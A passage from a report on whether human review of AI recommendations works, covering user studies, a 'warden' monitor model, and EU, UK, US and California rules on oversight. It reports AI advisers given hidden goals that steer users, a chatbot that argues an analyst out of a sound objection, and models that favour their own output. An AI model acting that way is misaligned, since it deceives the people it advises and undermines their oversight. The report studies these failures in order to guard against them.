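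Questioning the model worked for some people. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 40 of them, the participant got the model to contradict itself or combined its answers to different questions. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation. So the analyst's decision to question the system wasn't foolish. But GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a newer one that contradicts itself less would be harder to check this way.

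In their second study, the researchers let people check elsewhere, which the analyst seems to have needed, rather than giving them arguments for both sides. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read a written answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without chatbots. Half of them also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. This group got 73% right and the other group 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

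Both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when it was wrong. Offering later participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also got 73% right on average. Two of them outscored all 106 freelancers who had seen one.

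This result weakens the case for simply telling reviewers to check outside the chat. Someone who has just read a fluent answer may go looking for support for it. But the freelancers had a harder job than the analyst. Most of them knew little about the subjects, and the researchers had written the questions so that nobody could find the answer by searching for the wording. A route planner would have given the analyst a figure to compare directly with the system's. Outside checks are probably most useful when the reviewer decides beforehand what result would change her mind.

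### How much expertise protects

The mammogram experiment suggests that experience helps, but not enough. *Do as AI say* found a similar pattern among physicians who received diagnostic advice. Those with less expertise in the task agreed with the advice more readily, but physicians at every level often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice. They did so whether they thought it came from an AI or a colleague, so the weakness isn't specific to AI.

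The study of 20 professionals by Iqbal and colleagues shows in more detail what experts do differently. All of them worked at a large technology company, but only five were data scientists. The others were designers, product managers and software engineers. The researchers counted eight as experts, based on the participants' ratings of themselves. Participants had 30 minutes to build a model to predict which employees would leave a company, while thinking aloud and using an AI agent.

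The data didn't record who had left, so participants had to construct a substitute measure. If left to itself, the agent built that measure from the same variables it then used to predict the measure. The resulting model appeared more than 90% accurate, but this meant very little, because the task was like predicting people's weight in pounds from their weight in kilograms.

Fifteen people produced a model, and none of the 11 whose models had this flaw noticed it. Those 11 included four of the six experts who had produced a model and seven of the nine novices, a difference too small to mean much in a group this size. The experts understood their work better, scoring 51% on average when the researchers questioned them about it, compared with 22% for novices. But three of the eight experts scored zero. The ones who understood little had left nearly everything to the agent.

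Understanding took time, and participants who understood their work well had finished about 30% of the task, compared with 76% for the rest. A manager who saw only the finished work would probably prefer the second group. Job applicants who took the company's own version of the task had several days.

The participants also reviewed a flawed plan and a flawed analysis without any AI. Seventy percent noticed one error that was plain from the text, but almost nobody caught the errors that required comparing a claim with its evidence. In one case, the text discussed what a negative relationship between two things would mean, although the numbers showed practically no relationship, and all 20 people missed the mismatch. Organisations usually expect reviewers to make this kind of comparison. If hardly any professionals do it in a short session, a disciplinary body can't fairly treat a failure to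 do it as unusual carelessness. It could still fault a reviewer who had a specific doubt and didn't check it.

People who were more comfortable delegating to the AI felt more confident in their results, but their results were no better. Seven of the 12 novices also overestimated their own involvement, saying they would take a more active part than they did.

### A second AI that watches the conversation

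If people struggle to notice when an AI adviser is misleading them, a second AI might detect it for them. Wachowiak and colleagues built a "warden", a language model that reads the conversation as it happens and privately warns the user of possible manipulation. The warden can't block or change the adviser's messages, so the decision stays with the user.

They tested it on 120 online participants, each of whom made four decisions with an AI adviser. Two of the advisers had a hidden goal and two were honest. With a warden, the dishonest advisers' success rate fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. The warden reduced their success by 38 to 45 percentage points when people were choosing an investment, a strategy to pitch to a board or how much access to their files to give a program. When people were choosing between job candidates, the reduction was 19 points and not statistically significant.

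The warden was an older and weaker model than the advisers it watched. In simulations where AI models stood in for the users, even the weakest wardens cut the dishonest advisers' success rate from 34.7% to 13.5%. This is encouraging because an organisation may not have a model as capable as the one it needs to check.

The warden also made honest advice less effective, by 8.6 points. In the hiring task it sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the user. Whether it is worth having therefore depends on how common dishonest advisers are. Let *q* be the share of conversations in which the adviser has a hidden goal. If being steered and losing good advice are equally costly, the warden does more good than harm when

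$$35.0 \times q > 8.6 \times (1-q), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q > 0.20$$

Few workplaces would expect one adviser in five to have a hidden goal. But if being steered does ten times as much harm as losing good advice, the threshold for using a warden drops to about 2.4%. A warden may therefore make sense for purchasing staff who talk to suppliers' chatbots, and less sense for a planner who uses her own employer's system.

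A warden may not have helped the hospital analyst. Her system was wrong but had no hidden goal, and the trial didn't include an honest adviser that was mistaken. She would have gained more from a model that flagged replies with no new evidence on the point in dispute. Wachowiak and colleagues also can't yet say whether users responded to the content of the warnings or became more careful because they knew the warden was there. Users generally trusted the warden, so they might also follow it when it was wrong.

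Walsh reports a related proposal for "judge agents", language models whose only task is to criticise another AI's output and raise counterarguments. They would run all the time, so reviewers wouldn't have to remember to ask for criticism. Walsh mentions no trial of them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A judge agent with that preference might favour the system's answer over an analyst's correct one, especially if the judge and the system ran on the same model.

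In the study by Iqbal and colleagues, one participant had AI agents criticise each other's work, and another asked the agent whether its work met all the requirements. Both finished the whole task, but neither caught the circular model. A judge agent would probably be more useful if it had its own source of data, such as the ambulance service's journey times. It could then compare those times with the report's figures instead of forming a general opinion of the report.

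### Which remedies have evidence with professionals

Only two of these remedies have had a controlled trial with professionals, and neither clearly worked. Making pilots accountable had no significant effect, and forming a view first didn't help the physicians. Expertise gives some protection, but an employer can't add it to a review procedure as easily as a form. Training about specific errors has helped students, while wardens and arguments for both sides have helped online participants, at least when the AI was wrong or dishonest. No trial with professionals tested a remedy against a system that argued back.

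There is little evidence that a more careful person would have resisted the AI's persuasion during the conversation itself, so if an inquiry faults the analyst, it should be for not opening a route planner.

A trial could test the other remedies without much difficulty. Researchers would recruit working planners or auditors and give each one 40 reports to review over several weeks, with help from an ordinary chatbot. Ten would contain a serious error that the chatbot tends to defend when questioned. One group would review the reports as usual. A second would write down estimates of the main figures before opening each report, and would have to check any disputed figure outside the chat. The third group would also see the case against each recommendation, and the fourth would receive a warning whenever the chatbot's reply failed to address a reviewer's objection. The researchers would count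 the errors each group caught and the sound recommendations it rejected. They would also count the errors that reviewers noticed but let through, since these are the clearest signs of persuasion.

Such a trial needn't be large. Suppose reviewers normally catch 40% of the errors, and a remedy that raised this to 60% would be worth adopting. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of significance, each group would need to face about

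$$\frac{7.84 \times (0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6-0.4)^2} \approx 94$$

errors, if every error were a separate test. In practice some reviewers are simply better than others, so ten errors reviewed by one person tell researchers less than ten reviewed by ten people. With a moderate correlation of 0.2 between one person's results, the number of errors rises by a factor of 2.8, to about 263. At ten errors each, that means 27 reviewers per group, or 108 altogether, a little over twice as many as took part in the heart-sound trial. A large hospital group or accountancy firm could find that many among its own staff.

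## When the law counts human review as real

A hospital group whose analysts caught only four errors in ten in such a trial would probably not have broken the law, because legal tests of human review rarely depend on how many errors reviewers catch. They depend more on whether the reviewer understood the system, considered its output and had the power to reject it. A manager who approved 300 benefit refusals in an hour would fail most of these tests. It is less clear whether the analyst who questioned the drive time twice would pass them.

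Most of these laws wouldn't apply to her, since they mainly cover decisions about particular people, and a maternity closure affects everyone in the area. But the same wording applies to people who review loans, benefits and job applications, and a chatbot could talk them out of a sound doubt too. So suppose each law did apply to the closure.

### Five things a developer must make possible

The EU AI Act's main rules on human review apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's online copy of the current text, *Article 14*, lists five things, (a) to (e), that developers must enable overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

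Under item (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to detect when it isn't working properly. The analyst couldn't, because neither the report nor the replies mentioned that the system had ignored traffic. For the same reason, she couldn't interpret the output correctly, as item (c) requires. She assumed the "30 minutes" covered evening journeys, and nothing on the screen showed that it didn't.

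Under item (b), overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias. The developer would probably claim a notice was enough. The analyst might have had that notice in mind when she typed her first objection, but it wouldn't have prepared her for the replies.

The remaining items concern her power over the system. Item (d) covers the ability to disregard or override the output in any particular case, and item (e) covers the ability to halt the system safely, for example with a stop button. She could have refused to sign or closed the chat, but after reading the system's replies, she saw no reason to do either.

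The system therefore fails two of the five items, both because it didn't state its assumption that the roads were empty. Suppose the developer had printed that assumption, and the system had then persuaded the reviewer that evening traffic adds only a few minutes on rural roads. The system would arguably satisfy all five items, and the reviewer would still have signed off on a wrong figure. No item specifically covers how a system responds when a reviewer disagrees with it.

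### A second reviewer

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match like the one in Detroit could therefore be exempt from this check.

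A second reviewer might have helped the maternity unit. Suppose the system would talk 70% of analysts out of a sound doubt about the road. If two analysts both had the doubt and reviewed the report independently, the chance that both would drop it is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. But they would probably put similar questions to the same system and get similar answers, so the chance would be between 49% and 70%. If the second analyst had never driven the road and saw nothing to doubt, she would add no protection, and the chance would remain 70%. In Skitka's experiment with simulated flights, a second crew member also made no difference. How much a second reviewer helps depends largely on what "separately" means, since two people can work in different rooms and still consult the same chatbot.

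### What the hospital group would have to provide

The European Commission's *Article 26*, from the same online guide, would require the hospital group, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

The analyst was competent, and her knowledge of the road made her better qualified than most. She also had authority on paper, though her actual authority depends on how her managers treated people who refused to sign. The group is more exposed on training and support, because it gave her three days and apparently no warning about how the system handles objections. But the Act doesn't define "necessary", and it leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the oversight measures the developer specified. If the developer's instructions didn't say how long a review should take,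 a regulator would have to base most of its case on the word "support".

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for a period suited to its purpose, and at least six months. Suppose the analyst signed in May and the ambulance service noticed the 50-minute journeys in January. If the group had kept the logs for only six months, the evidence that she had objected twice might be gone. A regulator could argue that closing a maternity unit requires a longer period, but a chat transcript may not count as an automatic log.

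### Why a duty of awareness is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act's division of duties doesn't match the causes of automation bias. The Act expressly makes only the developer responsible for enabling awareness of the bias. But the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace, and the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload, training and working conditions. Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer's duty to provide training and support plausibly covers awareness too, though the Act doesn't say so explicitly.

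Awareness is also a state of mind, so it is hard to regulate. Developers may treat the duty as a requirement to print a notice, but Laux and Ruschemeier reject that reading because Article 14 requires effective oversight, and a notice that changes nothing isn't effective. In their view, evidence of automation bias could count as evidence that the developer or deployer had failed.

Proving that the bias occurred is difficult. One bad decision is rarely enough, since psychologists usually need many decisions to establish a bias, and repeating a hospital's review as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect regulators and courts to rely on experts, who could check the records for evidence such as time stamps that suggest inattention. The analyst's time stamps would count in her favour, so an expert would have to read the exchange itself to see that neither reply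 dealt with evening traffic.

It is also hard to show that bias led an overseer away from the correct outcome if nobody can agree on what that outcome was. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a recruitment tool whose developer counts it as fair if it selects every group at no less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. The tool picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%, so it fails the developer's test. The person overseeing it may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law has relied less on statistics of this kind. In the hospital example, a regulator could check the drive time against ambulance logs. But whether the smaller unit should have closed is a matter of judgement, and the regulator would struggle to prove that a chatbot had talked an analyst into the wrong view of that.

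Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards now being drafted under the Act refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. The Act names only one psychological bias, automation bias, and a standard limited to it could easily overlook persuasion. A broader standard would let regulators use evidence such as the trial in which a chatbot with hidden instructions misled doctors. Laux and Ruschemeier also worry about the opposite mistake, in which a developer afraid of fines encourages reviewers to reject too much, and a broader standard might discourage that too.

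### When the rules start and what they leave out

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Its preamble attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities.

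A system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private hospital's planning tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years, unless an update counted as a significant change. The regulation also softened an existing duty. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to take measures to support that understanding.

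The high-risk list leaves out most of the decisions that boards and ministers would call critical. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list of stand-alone uses as exhaustive. The list covers only certain uses within eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, migration and access to essential services. Acquisitions, factory closures and new pricing strategies aren't on it. A credit-scoring system is high-risk if it scores people, but not if it scores only companies. Laux and Ruschemeier cite the Commission's estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

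The law treats policy decisions similarly. A public authority's system is high-risk if it assesses whether individuals qualify for essential services such as healthcare, or decides who gets scarce hours of home care. The hospital's planning tool assessed roads and staffing, so it would almost certainly not be on the high-risk list, even though closing the unit affected far more people than one decision about home care.

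The European Commission gives an example that comes close to persuasion. A chatbot answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's application for care benefits, and the handler remains responsible for the final decision. The Commission treats the chatbot as high-risk because its answers materially influence that decision. A developer can't avoid the classification just by requiring a person to approve the result.

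The developer can avoid it by showing that the system does only a narrow or preparatory task. The European Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for a case handler, because the handler must still review the relevant information in them. This exemption relies heavily on the handler actually doing so. An accurate summary that omits one important finding could influence the handler as much as an argument would. The developer also initially assesses whether its own product qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier would require developers to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming an exemption.

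### A credit score that was itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an older test. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions cover decisions that a contract requires, that a law with adequate safeguards authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, identifies three conditions for the right to apply: a decision about an individual, solely automated processing and a serious effect.

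An organisation can avoid the second condition by having a person take the decision. European data protection authorities warned in 2018 guidelines that a token gesture isn't enough and the person needs the authority and competence to change the result.

A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave OQ a poor rating. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

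Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the court feared companies could otherwise get around Article 22. The agency could claim it had decided nothing, and the lender usually wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score, so the applicant couldn't get a proper explanation from either.

The European Commission later proposed changes to Article 22 as part of a wider revision of digital law. By March 2026, a draft from the Council, where member states' governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped those changes, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups.

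### Whether the SCHUFA reasoning reaches a persuaded reviewer

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the court considered the whole process of granting a loan, not just who had the formal power to decide. On their reading, a decision can be automated even when a person has real authority over it, and even when the developer and deployer have met their duties under the AI Act. The analyst's position is somewhat like the lender's, because she put her name to a figure she couldn't explain, produced by a system that had no formal power to decide.

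But there are good arguments against extending the judgment to her. The court relied on the German court's finding that a poor score led the lender to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", and one persuaded analyst doesn't establish a pattern like that. She also questioned the figure and considered the replies, while nothing suggests that lenders did the same with SCHUFA's scores. Finally, the case involved one company that held the information and another that made the decision, so it didn't settle how much independent work an organisation's own employee has to do.

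A claimant with access to the hospital group's records might have a better case. Suppose its analysts had reviewed 400 recommendations, objected to 40, and later dropped 28 of those objections. They would have accepted 388 recommendations, or 97%. That seems to fit "almost all cases", but the rate could be high because the system is usually right. If a recheck found that 20 of the 28 dropped objections had been sound, that would be strong evidence that the system was overcoming its reviewers' judgement. Yet those 20 cases are only 5% of the total, so they barely affect the acceptance rate.

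Under the SCHUFA test, careful review of an excellent system could therefore count as automated decision-making, while persuasion could go undetected in an office that rejects a fair number of recommendations. The court didn't say how high the rate has to be, so it isn't clear whether a rate like the 86% at Greenfields would be enough.

Winning the argument might not help the claimant much either. When an organisation relies on the exceptions for contracts or consent, Article 22 entitles the claimant to human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. But if the second reviewer asks the same chatbot about the complaint, she may get the same answer.

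### Meaningful involvement in Britain

British law now has its own version of this test. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depended on profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. The Act allows solely automated decisions more freely than the GDPR does, but requires safeguards such as a right to human intervention. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

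The analyst's review would probably count as real. In its AI guidance, written under the previous law, the Information Commissioner's Office expects reviewers to be able to go against a recommendation, to weigh it instead of applying it routinely, and to consider other factors. She had the authority to refuse, raised local traffic as another factor, and weighed the replies.

The fact that her involvement didn't change the outcome can't make it meaningless, because checking a correct recommendation doesn't change the outcome either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition would be a better standard, and her review fails it because the result didn't depend on the real drive time. A court could interpret "meaningful" this way, but it would then need evidence of what the reviewer would have done in a situation that never arose.

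### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulator has written a more detailed definition. Its rules on automated decision-making technology took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions about consumers' access to lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. They apply when the technology replaces human decision-making, or when a business uses its output to decide without human involvement.

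To count as involved, a person must meet three requirements:

- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output, along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The analyst had the required authority, but it is doubtful that she understood the output, because she didn't know that the drive times assumed empty roads. She may also have failed to meet the requirement to consider other relevant information. Apart from her own knowledge of the road, everything she used came from the system, and a route planner would have provided the kind of information the rule describes. California's wording is unusual in explicitly requiring a reviewer to analyse relevant information beyond the output. But it doesn't require an independent source, so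 a business could argue that the drive times and staffing data in the chatbot's later replies were enough.

If her review didn't count as human involvement, the business would have to tell consumers about the technology before using it, explain on request how it had affected them, and in many cases let them opt out. An earlier draft of the rules would have covered her case more clearly because it included technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, as it is in most cases of persuasion. The regulator removed that part before adopting the final version.

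### Reviewing the basis for medical advice

A 2016 US law exempts some software that advises doctors and other clinicians from regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a medical device. Among other requirements, the software must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so most radiology tools can't use it.

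In guidance it revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the data and logic behind their software's advice, summarise how they validated the software, and point out missing patient information. The FDA also discusses automation bias, and doubts that clinicians can properly review the basis for the advice when a decision is urgent.

If the hospital's system had to meet this test, it would fail because the developer did not disclose the traffic assumption. If the developer had disclosed it, the system would have a good chance of passing, however hard it argued for the wrong figure. The test may even favour a persuasive system, because pages of reasons seem to give the clinician more to review. But those reasons may not be what determined the answer, as in the experiments by Turpin and colleagues, and the clinician would then be carefully reviewing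 the wrong basis.

The revised guidance also relaxed the FDA's approach to software that offers only one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. That makes sense when there is only one good option. If there are two, software that presents only one could conceal a bias toward it, whereas listing both would at least show the clinician that she has a choice.

### The analyst's review under each test

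| Test | What it examines | Would her review pass if the test applied? | Why the test doesn't reach the closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4), from December 2027 | What the developer enables a reviewer to do | No, because the system didn't disclose its traffic assumption; arguably yes if it had | The planning tool isn't on the high-risk list |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5), from December 2027 | Separate checks by two people | No, because she reviewed it alone | It covers only remote biometric identification |
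| EU AI Act, Article 26(2), from December 2027 | Competence, training, authority and support | Uncertain, since three days may be too little support | The planning tool isn't on the high-risk list |
| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA | Whether the decision is automated in substance | Probably, unless the group's analysts accepted almost everything | The closure isn't a decision about an individual |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Meaningful human involvement | Probably | The closure isn't a decision about an individual |
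| California's rules, with compliance due by January 2027 | Understanding, analysis of relevant information, and authority | Doubtful, because she misread the figure and checked no outside source | They cover businesses' decisions about individual consumers |
| FDA test for clinical software | Whether a clinician can review the basis for the advice | No, because of the undisclosed assumption; probably yes if disclosed | The system didn't advise a clinician about a patient |

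## What rules for critical business and policy decisions would need to require

People who call for a human in the loop often don't say what that person should review, when, with what information, or with what authority to overrule the system. Chaturvedi and colleagues list this omission among the persistent gaps in the research they reviewed. A rule for critical decisions would have to settle these points before the analyst opens the chat, because there is little evidence that people can reliably hold on to a sound doubt once they read the system's arguments against it.

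Nobody seems to have tested a full set of such requirements together. The first would apply before the organisation had even bought a system.

### Persuasion tests before purchase

A supplier's accuracy figures don't show what happens when a user disagrees with the system. The hospital group could have refused to buy the system until that was tested. The developer, or preferably an outside laboratory, would run the trial that the developer skipped in the maternity case, with planners and known errors. The testers would count how often the system talked planners out of sound objections and how often it talked them out of mistaken ones.

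Suppose planners using one system drop 70% of their sound objections and 75% of their mistaken ones. With a rival system, they drop 30% and 65%. The first system is more persuasive and slightly better at correcting planners who are wrong. But it persuades planners almost as often when it is wrong as when it is right, so the rival is the better choice for a decision as serious as a closure.

If 40 planners each worked for two days at £400 a day, the test would cost £32,000, or £8 a report across 4,000 reports. The trials with doctors and data analysts show that researchers can measure this kind of influence. There is no evidence yet that buyers who demand such tests make fewer bad decisions.

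The results would also go out of date whenever the developer changed the model. Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that an organisation has no authority over the company that supplies the underlying model, and can only choose a different model, negotiate a better contract or rely on regulation. The contract should therefore require notice of every significant update and a repeat of the test.

### Sorting decisions by stakes and by whether anyone can check the answer

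Few recommendations need the full procedure. To identify them, the organisation would first ask how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it, then whether an independent source could settle the question in time. A suggested change to next week's rota is low-stakes, so checking a random sample of such suggestions is enough. The evening drive time is high-stakes but easy to check. It is much harder to check whether women in early labour will set out too late, which is also a high-stakes question, so the board needs other people's judgement as well as the system's.

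A senior manager outside the project should sort critical decisions from routine ones, because the project team saves time by calling its own decision routine. The sorting might take an hour. The case for sorting is based on regulators' practice and the work needed to review every decision, rather than on trials.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, takes a similar approach in a framework for its examiners. The OCC (2026) suggests classifying uses of AI by their possible consequences, by how much agency the bank hands over and by the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law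 firm's summary, lists reversibility as another factor. ("Super intelligence" is the OCC's new name for AI, following an executive order.)

This kind of sorting could miss persuasion. The hospital's system, for example, only drafted an internal report and had no power to close anything, so a manager who looked only at what the system could do by itself would have classed it as low-risk.

Relins and Birks doubt that organisations can sort by stakes, because the stakes depend on who uses the output later. A summary of a police incident may look like routine paperwork until a supervisor relies on it to decide whether a child needs protection. An organisation can partly solve this by sorting decisions instead of tools, and by sorting again when someone reuses an output. If the planning office had produced the 30-minute figure for a leaflet, someone would have to check it before the board used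 it to close a unit. For that to work, the figure would need a label showing that an AI system produced it and nobody had verified it.

Relins and Birks also argue that many minor uses can together change what an organisation believes, and sorting doesn't solve that. Sampling low-stakes outputs might reveal the problem, but probably only after staff had relied on them for a while.

### A named owner with time and authority

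Before anyone sees the recommendation, the board should name one senior person to answer for a high-stakes decision. Otherwise the blame can spread across so many people that nobody answers for the decision, or fall on the most junior person who signed. Chaturvedi and colleagues would make every sign-off, override and change to the system's settings traceable to a named person. In the hospital group, a director should own the closure decision, and the analyst should answer only for her own review.

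Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it. The director would therefore need the authority to postpone the board's vote, and would have to base the deadline on the work involved. She could first ask which of the 60 figures would reverse the recommendation if they were wrong. If there were five, she would only need to give the analyst time to check those properly.

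This might take six hours of the director's time and delay the vote. The evidence that naming an owner improves judgement is weak, since making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. The better reason to name an owner is that a director could extend the analyst's deadline, which she couldn't do herself.

### Facts checked outside the conversation

The analyst would have to check each of the five figures against a source that the system didn't supply before discussing that figure with the system. She would also write down beforehand what result would change her mind, such as an evening journey of more than 40 minutes. This is meant to prevent the mistake in *Mata*, where the lawyer asked ChatGPT to confirm its own citations.

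The order matters because the freelancers who researched a question after reading GPT-4's answer became more confident in that answer even when it was wrong. The source must also be separate. A second planning tool that used the same empty-road data would have confirmed the 30-minute figure, but the ambulance service's journey times would not have.

Five checks might take the analyst five hours. Many of the lawyers who filed invented quotations could have caught them with such a check, which is decent evidence that the method works for simple facts. No trial has tested it with professionals whose AI system generated arguments for the wrong answer.

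### The opposing case

When no outside source can settle a question, the board should see the best case against the recommendation, at the same length and based on the same data. This guards against a system that gives accurate information but leaves out evidence for the other side, such as the two local reports of babies born on the way to hospital.

The cheapest way to get an opposing case is to have the same system argue for keeping the unit open. But if it missed those reports the first time, it may miss them again. Midwives at the smaller unit would have more reason to look for them, and could probably write a good paper in two days if the group gave them the data. In a takeover, the directors could hire a second adviser whose fee doesn't depend on the deal.

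To find out whether both cases are equally well argued, the owner could give them to a few managers who don't know which option the system recommended. If they all think the same case is badly argued, the owner should send it back for revision. Sometimes, though, a case will be weaker because there is less to say for that option.

Online participants who read arguments for both answers were more accurate when the model was wrong, but trusted it too little when it was right. Requiring arguments for both answers therefore makes most sense when accepting a bad recommendation would be much worse than delaying a good one.

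### A second reviewer who has not talked to the system

A second reviewer would get the question and the underlying evidence, but not the chat or the system's written reasons. She would record her own answer before comparing it with the first reviewer's. If they disagreed, the owner would decide, and nobody could settle the matter by asking the system again.

Adding a second reviewer who is kept away from the system protects against one person giving up a sound doubt. It is probably the requirement that adds the most work, because much of the review has to be done twice. The evidence for it is thin. A second crew member made no difference in the simulated flights, although both people could see the faulty aid. Keeping the second reviewer away from the system should make her mistakes more independent of the first reviewer's, but this is an inference from how persuasion works, not a trial result.

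### Protection for reviewers who object

To remove the incentive to sign off on an AI system's recommendations, senior managers should promise not to discipline a reviewer for a bad outcome if she made the required checks and recorded a specific reason for her decision. The promise should apply whether she approved or refused the recommendation. Managers should also not set targets for how many recommendations reviewers accept.

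The protection shouldn't cover a reviewer who rejects everything without giving reasons. Even with that limit, reviewers would delay some sound recommendations by objecting wrongly. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe that human oversight depends partly on whether the institution is willing to accept the drawbacks of an override. The evidence that protection would help is indirect and comes mainly from the mock jurors who judged radiologists more harshly for disagreeing with an AI that turned out to be right.

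### The full exchange on record

Most of the Greenfields analysts repeated the agent's arguments without mentioning the agent, so an inquiry can't rely on a reviewer's memory of why she agreed. The organisation should keep the whole conversation, the system's standing instructions, the model version, the reviewer's first estimate and the results of her outside checks. Chaturvedi and colleagues found no standard format for recording how a system produced a particular output, so buyers would have to specify one in the contract.

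Storing text costs very little, but the record may contain sensitive information, such as patients' details or a company's takeover plans. Reviewers may also ask fewer frank questions if they expect their managers, or the other side's lawyers, to read them. The group could limit these risks by letting managers see only totals, such as how many objections reviewers had dropped, and opening full transcripts only for an audit or inquiry. It should keep the record for as long as people might reasonably challenge the decision, which for a maternity closure means years.

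The totals also support systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many outputs and changes the system or the way people use it. Gaube and colleagues distinguish this from real-time oversight, which corrects a single output. The analyst could provide only real-time oversight.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

An organisation could meet all these requirements and still not know whether its reviewers catch errors. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that few studies test whether human oversight stops harmful outputs, and that researchers rarely measure override rates in real workplaces. The organisation could get its own figures from a seeded-error test, which counts how many deliberately planted errors reviewers catch.

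Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 40% of the errors stops 20 and lets 30 through. A second, independent reviewer with the same catch rate stops another 12, which leaves 18. But if the second reviewer reads only the AI-written rationale and catches 10%, she stops just three, which leaves 27:

$$50 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 18 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 50 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 27$$

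A regulator who asked only how many people had reviewed each recommendation would see no difference between the two arrangements.

Even 18 is optimistic, because the errors that got past the first reviewer are probably harder to spot. If every reviewer would spot the same 20 of the 50 errors and none would spot the other 30, the second reviewer would catch no further errors.

To measure a catch rate, an auditor needs enough errors. If *p* is the true catch rate, the number needed to estimate it within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, is

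$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{0.10^2}$$

The auditor needs the most errors, about 96, when *p* is 50%. If reviewers caught 38 of the 96, their true catch rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. This assumes that each error is an independent test. If each reviewer faced ten errors, with the same moderate correlation as in the proposed trial of remedies, the auditor would need about 269 errors.

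Adding 96 errors to 1,000 live recommendations would raise the number of mistakes from 50 to 146. Reviewers might notice and become unusually careful. A large office could spread the errors over a year and measure its reviewers as a group. A board that makes three critical decisions a year would have to use practice cases instead, perhaps old decisions whose results are known.

The auditor would also have to plant errors that the system will defend. If she only changed a number in the finished report, the system might correct it as soon as someone asked, but if she changed the drive times in its source data, it would probably argue for the wrong figure, as it did with the analyst. She could then tell from the log whether a reviewer missed the error or noticed it and gave in. The test should also count the sound recommendations that reviewers reject, and the auditor must remove every planted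 error before anyone acts on it.

Airport security already uses a version of this method, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. These tests don't measure whether screeners can resist persuasion, but they show that an employer can test people during ordinary work.

### What the procedure would cost

The costs for the closure might look like this, with staff time at £150 an hour, as before.

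| Requirement | Who must act | Invented cost for the closure |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion test before purchase | Developer, at the buyer's insistence | £8 |
| Sorting the decision | Senior manager outside the project | £150 (1 hour) |
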